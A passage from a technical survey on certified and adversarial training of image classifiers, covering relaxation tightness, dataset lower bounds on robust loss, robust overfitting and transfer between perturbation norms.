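| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Poor optimisation must explain at least part of why hBox training gives lower certified accuracy than IBP training. hBox is provably tighter than IBP, so for any fixed weights it certifies every example that IBP certifies. The weights from IBP training would therefore have a certified accuracy of at least 86.8% under hBox. Training with hBox reached only 83.7%, so it missed better weights for the same network. Jovanović and colleagues prove more generally that a perfect optimiser maximising certified accuracy would never do worse with a strictly tighter relaxation.

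One cause is that some tight relaxations make the training loss jump. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below with one of two lines. If the ReLU's input z ranges from −1 to u, CROWN uses the line 0 when u is at most 1 and the line z otherwise. A change in the weights that moves u from 0.99 to 1.01 drops the neuron's lower bound from 0 to −1, and the gradient just before the jump does not reflect it. IBP has no such jumps, and its loss is also less sensitive to small changes in the weights. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) treats high sensitivity as a sign of many local minima, and proposes smoothing the loss so that training can benefit from tighter bounds.

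IBP's looseness may not be a fundamental limit either. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof by Baader and colleagues (2020) that IBP-certifiable networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Good weights for IBP therefore exist in a large enough network, although the proof gives no practical way to find them.

Two results from 2026 suggest that certified training still misses better weights. Kaulen and colleagues retuned existing methods with an automated search over settings such as the learning rate and the weight on the verifier's bound. For most methods, they found settings that improved on the published combinations of clean and certified accuracy. They also concluded that recent progress was smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially for large budgets, because uneven tuning caused much of the apparent difference between methods.

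De Palma first trained a network adversarially, then used it as a teacher. During certified training, a second network learned to match the teacher's internal features while also lowering its own loss. This significantly improved the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, and the second network's certified robustness was much higher than its teacher's. Both networks had the same architecture, so the improvement did not require a larger class of networks.

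## Lower bounds on the best achievable robust loss

A verifier proves an upper bound on the robust loss of one set of weights. Showing that these weights are the best also requires a lower bound that holds for every other set. Researchers can get one by finding the lowest robust error that any classifier could have on the training data, including classifiers that no network can represent. If a verifier shows that a trained network matches this minimum, the network is globally optimal, regardless of its architecture or training method.

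### Points that no classifier can protect together

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives a lower bound on robust loss for two classes. If a positive and a negative training point have overlapping perturbation sets, the adversary can move both to the same input. The classifier gives that input a single label, so it gets at least one of the two points wrong. With a perturbation budget of ε, this happens when the points are at most 2ε apart.

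The number of conflicts can exceed the number of errors, because one point may conflict with many others, and an error on that point resolves all of those conflicts. The bound therefore uses a matching, a set of conflicting pairs that share no points. Every classifier makes an error on at least one point in each pair, and these errors fall on different points, so it makes at least as many errors as there are pairs in the largest matching.

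Some classifier makes exactly that many. König's theorem, a classical result about graphs whose edges all run between two groups, says that the largest matching has as many pairs as the smallest set of points that touches every conflict. Take such a set and give up on its points. No conflicts remain among the other points, so a classifier can protect all of them by predicting +1 within ε of any remaining positive point and −1 everywhere else. For n training points,

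least robust error = (pairs in the largest matching) / n

The adversary can use the matching to move each matched pair to a shared input. Every classifier then makes at least this many errors, even if the adversary has to commit to these moves before seeing the classifier. Weak duality therefore gives the exact optimum here, whereas it gave only a useless bound of 0 for the loss (θ − δ)².

Bhagoji and colleagues state the result in terms of optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Moving probability from a positive point to a negative one costs nothing if the two conflict, and 1 per unit otherwise. If the classes are equally likely and C is the lowest total cost of moving the positive distribution onto the negative one, then

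least robust error = (1 − C) / 2

This form also applies to continuous distributions, under mild conditions, and to attacks that no distance can describe, such as erasing pixels.

Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, proves the lower bound for a still broader class of attack models, but notes that the bound may then lie below the true optimum. For attacks limited by a distance, the bound is exact if every two inputs have another input halfway between them. This is true of images with real-valued pixels but may not be true of images with whole-number pixels, since an adversary with a budget of 1.5 cannot move both 10 and 13 to 11.5.

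### Six points on a line

Let the positive points be at 0, 2 and 5, and the negative points at 1, 3.5 and 9.

| Budget ε | Conflicts (positive, negative) | Largest matching | Least robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | (0, 1), (2, 1) | 1 pair | 1/6 |
| 0.8 | (0, 1), (2, 1), (2, 3.5), (5, 3.5) | 2 pairs | 2/6 |

At ε = 0.6, both conflicts involve the negative point at 1. A classifier that misclassifies this point can classify the other five robustly by predicting −1 between 2.75 and 4.25 and above 7, and +1 elsewhere. At ε = 0.8, the pairs (0, 1) and (2, 3.5) form a largest matching, and every conflict involves the point at 1 or the point at 3.5. A classifier that misclassifies those two points needs only one boundary, at 7. The transport formula gives the same result, since two thirds of the positive distribution can move at zero transport cost, so C = 1/3 and the least error is (1 − 1/3)/2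 = 1/3.

Suppose a verifier proves that some network has a robust error of 2/6 at ε = 0.8. The network's weights are then a global optimum for robust error, because no classifier of any kind does better on these six points. If the verified error is 3/6, the network makes at most one more robust error than the best network of its architecture, and may already be the best.

If the lower bound on robust error is 2/6, an attack that finds an error of 2/6 does not prove that the classifier is optimal, because the attack may have missed errors. An attack that finds only 1/6 must have missed at least one error, because no classifier can have a robust error below 2/6. The lower bound can therefore show that an attack is weak without using a verifier.

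### A bound on cross-entropy

Networks usually train on cross-entropy, so a bound on the error rate does not settle whether training has reached its own objective. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, find the lowest robust cross-entropy for two classes. For each training point, let q be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to the correct class anywhere in the point's perturbation set. If two points conflict, their values of q add up to at most 1, because the two class probabilities at the shared input add up to 1. Conversely, some classifier achieves any values between 0 and 1 that respect these limits. The bound is therefore the solution of a convex problem:

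minimise the average of −ln q, subject to q + q′ ≤ 1 for every conflicting pair

These losses use natural logarithms, so a classifier that gives both classes even odds everywhere has a loss of ln 2, about 0.693.

For the six points at ε = 0.8, the best values of q are 0.6 for the three positive points, 0.4 for the negative points at 1 and 3.5, and 1 for the negative point at 9, which has no conflicts. The lowest robust cross-entropy is 0.561. The lowest robust error, 0.333, is a much weaker lower bound on cross-entropy. It is valid because −ln q is never less than 1 − q.

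### Comparison with trained networks

The 2019 paper compared the bound on robust error with the robust error of adversarially trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Each task used 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 and an ℓ2 budget of ε. To compute the bound, Bhagoji and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of images from different classes, marked the pairs at most 2ε apart, and ran a standard matching algorithm.

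They found that the gap between the networks and the bound widened as the budget grew. Training stopped converging above a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is the most striking because the 2021 paper found that the lowest possible loss there stays at zero up to a budget of about 4.0, even with all 5,000 training images per class. A classifier with no robust errors on the training images therefore existed at budgets where training failed to converge. The networks' errors were measured with PGD attacks, which can miss adversarial examples, so the true gaps are at least as large as the measured ones.

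The gap in cross-entropy was smaller. In the 2021 paper, Bhagoji and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the Fashion-MNIST task and used AutoAttack to measure its robust loss on the training data.

| Training | ε = 4.6 | ε = 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.349 | 0.451 |
| Adversarial training with soft labels | 0.326 | 0.419 |
| Lowest possible for any classifier | 0.305 | 0.401 |

The soft labels are the optimal classifier's probabilities, taken from the bound, with a minimum value for the correct class. The network trains towards them instead of towards a probability of 1 for the correct class. Training on these labels removed about half of the gap at ε = 4.6 and nearly two thirds at ε = 5.0. If the attack measured both networks equally well, the same architecture had better weights that ordinary adversarial training did not find.

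However, the measured losses may be too low. At ε = 5.0, a ResNet-50 had a measured robust training loss of 0.387, below the supposed minimum of 0.401. Unless the two figures come from different images, the attack must have missed perturbations with a higher loss. It may have missed them for the ResNet-18 too, so that network's measured loss is only weak evidence that it is close to the optimum.

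### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the perturbation sets of three points from different classes may share an input, so constraints on pairs of points no longer capture every conflict. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) require the values of q to add up to at most 1 in every group of points from different classes whose perturbation sets have a common input. Maximising the average q under these constraints is a linear program, and 1 minus the maximum is the lowest achievable robust error.

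This is the optimum for classifiers that may randomise. A deterministic classifier may be unable to reach it, as the earlier example with five points in a ring showed. The gap can arise with only three equally likely points from different classes. If each pair of perturbation sets overlaps but no input lies in all three, a randomised classifier can give every point q = 1/2, for a robust error of 1/2. A deterministic classifier can protect only one point, so its lowest robust error is 2/3. If all three sets share an input, the lowest error is 2/3 for both kinds of classifier.

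Finding the best deterministic classifier means finding the largest set of points without conflicts. König's theorem makes this easy for two classes, but for three or more the problem is NP-hard. Dai and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound on the best deterministic error, using a generalisation of the Caro–Wei theorem. The basic version puts the points in random order and keeps each point that comes before all the points it conflicts with. A point with k conflicts is kept with probability 1/(k + 1). For the six points at ε = 0.8, the expected number of points kept is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 3, so some classifier has an error of at most 3/6, compared with the true optimum of 2/6.

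The linear program becomes too large with ten classes and full datasets, so Dai and colleagues leave out the constraints for larger groups. Removing constraints cannot raise the computed error, so the result is still a valid lower bound, and it seems to be only slightly weaker. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 3, adding 3 million groups of three points and 10 million groups of four did not change the bound. At small budgets, the lower bound is close to the Caro–Wei upper bound, so the optimum lies in a narrow range between them.

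With three classes, trained networks were much further from the optimum than in the two-class experiments. Dai and colleagues trained a large network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each of planes, birds and ships. They used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and perturbed inputs, because it did better than PGD training. The robust error on the training images stayed close to 0.6 at a perturbation budget where the optimum is near 0. Always predicting the same class would give an error of 0.667.

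They also compared the bounds for ten classes with the best certified networks on a public leaderboard.

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Certified error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% | 0 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% | 0 |

This comparison exaggerates how badly training fails. Certified error counts an example as an error whenever the verifier could not settle it, and leaderboards normally use test images, whereas the bound applies to the training images.

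*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, October 2025) extended the bounds to cross-entropy with any number of classes. For a fixed perturbation budget, the problem has the same constraints as Dai and colleagues' linear program, but its objective is the average of −ln q. If three equally likely points share an input, each gets q = 1/3, and the lowest cross-entropy is ln 3, about 1.10, while the bound on error gives only 0.667. The paper also covers quadratic loss and a family of losses between the 0-1 loss and cross-entropy. A bound for any loss in this family is also valid for cross-entropy, which helps when the cross-entropy problem is too hard to solve.

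The experiments are small. One used three classes of 20 random points in the plane, and the other used 50 MNIST images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. In both, the cross-entropy bound was higher, and therefore sharper, than the bound from the 0-1 loss, as the theory requires. The MNIST bound rose in steps as the ℓ∞ budget grew. At large budgets, the solver failed to converge for cross-entropy but still produced a bound for an intermediate loss. The experiments did not compare these bounds with trained networks, so they don't show how close training comes to them.

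### Budgets at which the bound is zero

A lower bound of zero cannot help certify that a network is optimal, because a network that matches it has zero robust error on the training data and is optimal with or without the bound. The bound still shows that the data do not force any errors, so any errors a network makes have another cause.

The bound is often zero at the budgets researchers use. For the two-class MNIST task, it becomes positive only at an ℓ2 budget of about 3.0, which is enough to turn nine pixels from black to white. The bound is even less useful for ℓ∞ budgets, because at ε = 8/255 a single pixel value that differs by more than 16/255 prevents two images from conflicting. In the 2019 experiments, the ℓ∞ bound for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was almost always zero below a budget of 0.5, at which the adversary can turn every image the same shade of grey. For CIFAR-10, it became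 positive only above about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255.

### Architecture or training

A network can miss the bound because training did not find the best weights, or because no weights of that architecture reach it. The six points show the second case. At ε = 0.6, the bound over all classifiers is 1/6, but reaching it takes three boundaries and a linear classifier has only one. The best linear classifier has a robust error of 2/6, so a training method that found it would still appear to fall short. At ε = 0.8, the bound is 2/6 and a linear classifier reaches it. Meeting the bound proves that a network is globally optimal, but a network that misses it may still be optimal for its architecture.

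Dai and colleagues leave open which cause explains their gap. They tried larger networks, which helped slightly at small budgets and not at all at large ones. The capacity argument of Gao and colleagues also gives some reason to suspect that training is the cause. The required capacity is on the order of 9 million for 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the network in the three-class experiment has about 36 million weights, though meeting this condition may not be enough.

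Finding a better network of the same architecture is more direct evidence that training has failed. In the 2021 paper, a ResNet-18 with tanh activations ended training on the two-class MNIST task at ε = 3.0 with a robust cross-entropy of 13.0. Setting the last layer's weights to zero would have given both classes equal probability on every input and a loss of 0.693, so the trained weights were far from a global optimum. With ReLUs, the same training reached a loss of 0.106.

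The duality proof for quadratic networks avoids the ambiguity because its lower bound applies only to that architecture.

### The training sample and the population

These dataset bounds all concern a finite set of training images. The best classifier for the population is also a candidate on each sample, so the minimum robust error on a sample is, on average, no higher than the minimum on the population, and it can be far lower.

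Two overlapping normal distributions illustrate the difference between the population bound and the finite-sample bound. The two classes are equally likely, with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The adversary's best attack is again to shift each class towards the other by ε, and the best boundary stays at 0, as the 2019 paper proves. The lowest achievable robust error on the population is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1 − ε, which is 15.9% without an adversary and 30.9% with ε = 0.5. But two points drawn from these distributions almost never coincide, so the corresponding bound on any finite sample is zero at ε = 0.

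The gap between the sample and population bounds grows with the number of input dimensions, because random points in a high-dimensional space lie far apart. In the 2021 paper's experiments with two bell-shaped classes, the two bounds were close in two dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the sample bound was still zero at perturbation budgets where the population bound was positive. On the image datasets, using more images raised the bound. A zero bound for CIFAR-10 therefore does not show that a perfect robust classifier exists for new images.

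A network can also match the sample bound and still do badly on new data. The 2021 paper reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 reached a robust training loss of 0, as measured by the attack. On test images, its robust loss was about 1 and its robust accuracy was just above 50%. Bhagoji and colleagues describe this as very far from the optimal loss of 0, but that optimum applies to the training images, where the network had already reached it against the attack. Better optimisation of the same objective could not have lowered the measured training loss further, so the poor test results must have come from a failure to generalise.

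## What a global optimum implies about robustness in use

A proof that a network's weights minimise the robust loss on the training data does not by itself show that the network resists attacks on new inputs, that it makes few errors, that any other optimal network would do as well, or that the network resists attackers who ignore the modelled budget. Experiments contradict several of these assumptions.

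### New data

The robust error on new data can rise while the robust loss on the training data is still falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this robust overfitting. In their replication of the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, they cut the learning rate after 100 passes through the data and again after 150. Shortly after the first cut, the robust test error fell to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the training loss continued to improve. They found the same pattern on other datasets, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the rest:

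| Dataset | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The results in the middle column are slightly too good because Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose the best stopping point. When they instead stopped a smaller CIFAR-10 network according to its error on 1,000 held-out training images, its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best stopping point.

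Nobody has shown that the final weights in these experiments were globally optimal. But they had a lower training loss than the earlier weights and were less robust on new images, so minimising the training loss further may well make a network less robust. Wider networks still overfitted, but they had lower robust test error both at their best and at the end of training, so using a smaller network is not the remedy. Penalties on large weights and two standard ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the overfitting is worse for larger perturbation budgets and fairly mild at 2/255.

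One explanation is how quickly the loss rises around the final weights. The training and test losses have their minima in slightly different places, so the loss should rise less on new data when the weights are in a flat region. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, shifted each layer's weights in random directions by up to half their length and measured the rise in robust loss. Across their CIFAR-10 networks, this rise had a correlation of 0.85 with the robust test loss. Their basic network had a robust error of 10.7% on training images and 62.8% on test images. Adding AutoAugment, which randomly distorts the training images, raised the training figure to 47.9% but lowered the test figure to 54.0%, so choosing the network with the lower training error would have meant choosing the one that was less robust on test images.

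Flatness is hard to turn into a robustness guarantee, even at a global optimum. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a counterexample to a certificate that other researchers had derived from flatness. Three training examples all have the input x = 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The model that minimises the average loss gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. The average gradient is zero at this optimum only because the three examples' gradients cancel, but the certificate treats each example's gradient as zero. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on an example with label 1 by 0.0023, more than 210 times the certificate's bound.

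A theorem in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, April 2026) describes an extreme case of overfitting in regression, where a network predicts a number from d inputs. The network is wide enough for the neural tangent kernel to describe it. It learns from n examples whose labels contain Gaussian noise, and its training is not adversarial. An adversary can then move a new input by a distance of up to r. The adversarial risk is the average, over new inputs, of the largest squared difference the adversary can create between the prediction and the true value at the original input.

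If training continues until the network fits every noisy label exactly, the adversarial risk is at least a constant times log(n·rᵈ). For fixed d, this bound grows without limit as n·rᵈ tends to infinity, meaning that more and more training inputs lie within the adversary's reach. For example, with inputs spread evenly over a unit square, r = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, about 79 training inputs lie within r of a typical new input. The largest noise value among them averages about 2.4 standard deviations, and the adversary can move the new input to the point where the network reproduces that noise exactly. With a million examples, about 7,900 training inputs are within reach and the largest noise value averages about 3.8 standard deviations, so extra data makes the network more vulnerable.

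Stopping training at the right time avoids this. If the true function is smooth enough, the adversarial risk of the early-stopped network is of order r² + n^(−2s/(2s+d)), where s measures the smoothness. No method can achieve a better rate over all such functions. Hou and colleagues also prove that the adversarial risk diverges for a specially designed kernel method that fits all the noise, even though its ordinary prediction error tends to zero, so low error on unaltered new data does not guarantee robustness.

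The network that fits every label is a global optimum of the ordinary training loss, not of the robust loss. Robust training with the same r would penalise a spike at one noisy example, because the spike would also lie in the perturbation sets of neighbouring examples. The theorem therefore shows a danger of fully minimising the ordinary loss, but it does not prove that robust training fails in the same way.

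Fu and Wang (2023) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* that, with squared loss, a very wide network gradually loses the benefit of adversarial training and ends up like one trained without an adversary. However, they replaced the limit on the size of the perturbation with a limit on how fast the attack moves. Under squared loss, the attack's speed is proportional to the current error, so an attack that starts from a perfectly fitted training input does not move. An attack that searched the whole perturbation set could still find errors nearby, so the change of limit may be partly responsible for the result.

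Robust learning can also need much more labelled data than ordinary learning, as *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes in its review of explanations for robust overfitting.

### Loss and errors

A low robust loss limits the robust error because robust cross-entropy, computed with base-2 logarithms, is an upper bound on robust error. If its lowest value on the training data is 0.2, the adversary can cause errors on at most 20% of those examples. But if the lowest value is 1.5, the bound is above 100%, so it doesn't limit the errors, and proving that 1.5 is the global minimum does not tighten it.

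An adversary that maximises cross-entropy exactly can still fail to find an error, even in a linear classifier. Robey and colleagues give an example with a two-dimensional input and three classes, whose scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the adversary has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8.

| Perturbation | Scores | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0 | 0.80 | correct |
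| (0, 0.8), highest cross-entropy | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1.40 | correct |
| (0.57, 0.57), highest margin of a wrong class | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 1.33 | wrong |

Cross-entropy depends on the scores of both wrong classes, whereas an error requires only one of them to score higher than the correct class. The adversary that maximises cross-entropy therefore uses the whole allowed perturbation to lower the correct class's score, but that score remains the highest.

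Robey and colleagues propose a game in which the adversary maximises the margin of a wrong class over the correct one while the learner still lowers the cross-entropy, so the game is no longer zero-sum. They call the attack BETA and the training method BETA-AT. On CIFAR-10, the attack needs nine searches per image, one for each wrong class.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested each with five attacks. The next table gives the lowest accuracy across the five attacks, for both the weights that did best on held-out images and the final weights. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts more emphasis on misclassified examples.

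| Training | Best weights | Last weights |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 45.3% | 45.3% |

BETA-AT hardly overfitted, but its best weights were only slightly more robust than those from the other methods. Robey and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting is an artefact of using the wrong objective for the adversary. The objective cannot fully explain poor robustness on new data. With two classes, both objectives pick the same perturbation, yet the two-class CIFAR-10 network of Bhagoji and colleagues did badly on new images despite fitting its training data. Stutz and colleagues also largely prevented robust overfitting with AutoAugment while keeping the usual adversary.

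Minimizing cross-entropy, the usual surrogate, is sound for the learner because it lowers an upper bound on the error, and Robey and colleagues keep it for this purpose. For the adversary, the mismatch between the surrogate and the error has a modest measured effect. Against the best PGD-trained weights, a 10-step BETA attack left 43.6% of images correctly classified and a 40-step PGD attack left 45.9%. Against the last weights, PGD was the stronger attack. BETA is still a useful check because it came within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine leading networks and ran about five times as fast.

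Loss and error diverge most when the loss is high. The robust test loss of Stutz and colleagues' basic network rose to about 4 (using natural logarithms), while a network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of only 2.3. In that range, a lower loss mostly means the network is less confident in its wrong answers. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give less extreme probabilities, substantially reduced the robust test loss but lowered the robust error only from 62.8% to 61.2%. Adding random label noise, which has the same average effect on the labels, lowered the error to 56.2%.

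### Optima that disagree

The robust training loss depends only on the network's outputs inside the perturbation sets of the training points. Two networks that give the same outputs there have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere.

Take two training points, x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1, and a budget of 0.5. Consider the networks

A(x) = 2x

B(x) = 2x − 10·max(0, x − 1.5)

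Networks A and B both fit in an architecture with three ReLU neurons, two of which produce 2x. In B, the third neuron lowers the output only at inputs above 1.5, so the networks are identical on the two perturbation sets, which run from 0.5 to 1.5 and from −1.5 to −0.5. Their worst margin on these sets is 1, so each has a robust hinge loss of zero and is a global optimum. But at x = 2, A outputs 4 and B outputs −1. If a new example there has the label +1, only A classifies it correctly.

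They also differ under a larger budget. At ε = 0.9, the adversary can move the first training point to 1.9, where A outputs 3.8 and B outputs −0.2. A's robust training error remains zero, while B's rises to 1/2. A penalty on large weights would favour A here, but it does not depend on the labels of unseen inputs, so it will not always favour the better classifier.

With images, the loss leaves the network's behavior undetermined over far more of the input space. At 8/255, the perturbation sets of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images together fill at most about 10⁻³⁶⁸⁹ of the space of possible pixel values. The rest of the space is mostly noise, but it also contains every test image that is not a near-copy of a training image.

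Some of the optima may do well on new data. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that infinitely many large networks do so while having a robust training error as close to zero as desired. The result requires good-quality data, well-separated classes and a suitable budget, and it does not show that training will find one of these networks. The lookup-table function in the convergence proof of Zhang and colleagues also fits the training data robustly, but its output is close to zero away from the training points. A proof that a training method reaches a robust loss near zero therefore does not show which kind of network the method returns.

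### Other norms and budgets

An optimum for one perturbation set guarantees almost nothing about another. For d inputs, the ℓ2 length of a perturbation lies between its largest single change and √d times that change, as *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes. A network that is robust on an image under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is therefore guaranteed to be robust under an ℓ2 budget of 8/255, but the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 128/255, sixteen times as large. An adversary with this budget can change one pixel value by 128/255, far outside the ℓ∞ set, although spreading the budget evenly over all 3,072 values changes each by only about 2.3/255, well inside the set.

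In practice, robustness often extends beyond what the guarantee covers. *Generalist++* (2025) compares ResNet-18 networks under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. The first row below shows ordinary adversarial training, which conventionally uses the ℓ∞ budget. The second shows training on the average of the losses for the two norms. The third shows the paper's method, which trains a separate network for each norm and periodically averages their weights.

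| Training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-100, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 44.4% | 57.0% | 23.9% | 26.9% |
| Average of both losses | 39.5% | 61.3% | 16.8% | 33.2% |
| Generalist, both norms | 46.2% | 65.1% | 24.2% | 38.3% |

Ordinary adversarial training gave considerable ℓ2 robustness, but 8 percentage points less than the best method on CIFAR-10 and 11 less on CIFAR-100. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) therefore overstates the limits of adversarial training by claiming that it defends effectively only against the attacks used in training.

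Transfer can also fail almost completely. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3. It classified 90.3% of test digits correctly under such attacks, but only 13.6% under ℓ2 attacks of size 2 and 4.2% under ℓ1 attacks, where the absolute changes sum to at most 10. The network's first layer contained filters that acted as thresholds, which can remove small changes to every pixel but not large changes to a few. Testing with PGD alone would have missed much of this failure, because gradient-based attacks did not find many of the ℓ2 and ℓ1 errors.

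One can instead define the perturbation set as the union of the sets for all three norms. The lowest robust loss over this union is at least as high as the lowest for any one norm, because the adversary has more options. Maini and colleagues trained for this union with an attack that tries a step in each norm and keeps the most damaging one. The resulting network classified 58.4% of digits correctly under all the attacks together, compared with 3.7% for the ℓ∞-trained network. Under ℓ∞ attacks alone, however, the union-trained network's accuracy was only 62.7%. The union still excludes some changes, such as rotations of the image, which can alter many pixels by a large amount.

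### What a proof of optimality settles

A proved optimum gives a reference value for one architecture, dataset, loss and perturbation set. Researchers can then measure how far other training methods fall short of it. Without it, they can't tell whether a robust loss of 0.6 is close to the minimum or twice the minimum.

The reference value also does not depend on the learning rate, the random starting weights or when training stops. These settings have distorted comparisons between methods. TRADES originally appeared to improve substantially on PGD training, with a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues then reached 42.3% with PGD training by stopping early, using the same architecture and the same kind of attack. Maini and colleagues found that one simple method of training against several norms exceeded 40% robust accuracy on MNIST in only a tenth of the settings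 they tried, so a failed run of such a method is weak evidence about the best weights available.

Even with a solver that reaches a global optimum, the user must choose the budget and any penalty, and if several networks are optimal, the solver's settings may determine which one it returns. Stopping early would mean giving up the optimum. However, Hou and colleagues point out that stopping their idealised network at time t acts much like a penalty of strength 1/t, so adding a penalty to the objective may provide the benefit of early stopping. The weight penalties that Rice and colleagues tried did not match early stopping, but their experiments used ordinary training and so did not test the global optimum of a penalised objective.

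Finally, if a network fails despite a proof of optimality, the cause must be the model class, the data or the objective, not poor optimisation. If the robust error on the training data is high, the lower bound over all classifiers gives the part that is unavoidable on that data. Any error above that bound comes from the architecture, the surrogate loss or the penalty. If the training error is low but the test error is high, the training data did not determine the right behaviour on new inputs, and more data or another way of choosing between the optima may help. If the network fails only under attacks outside the perturbation set, the objective covered the wrong attacks. For example, the quadratic network that predicted the majority class for every input was a global optimum, so its designers could rule out the optimiser and examine the perturbation budget.
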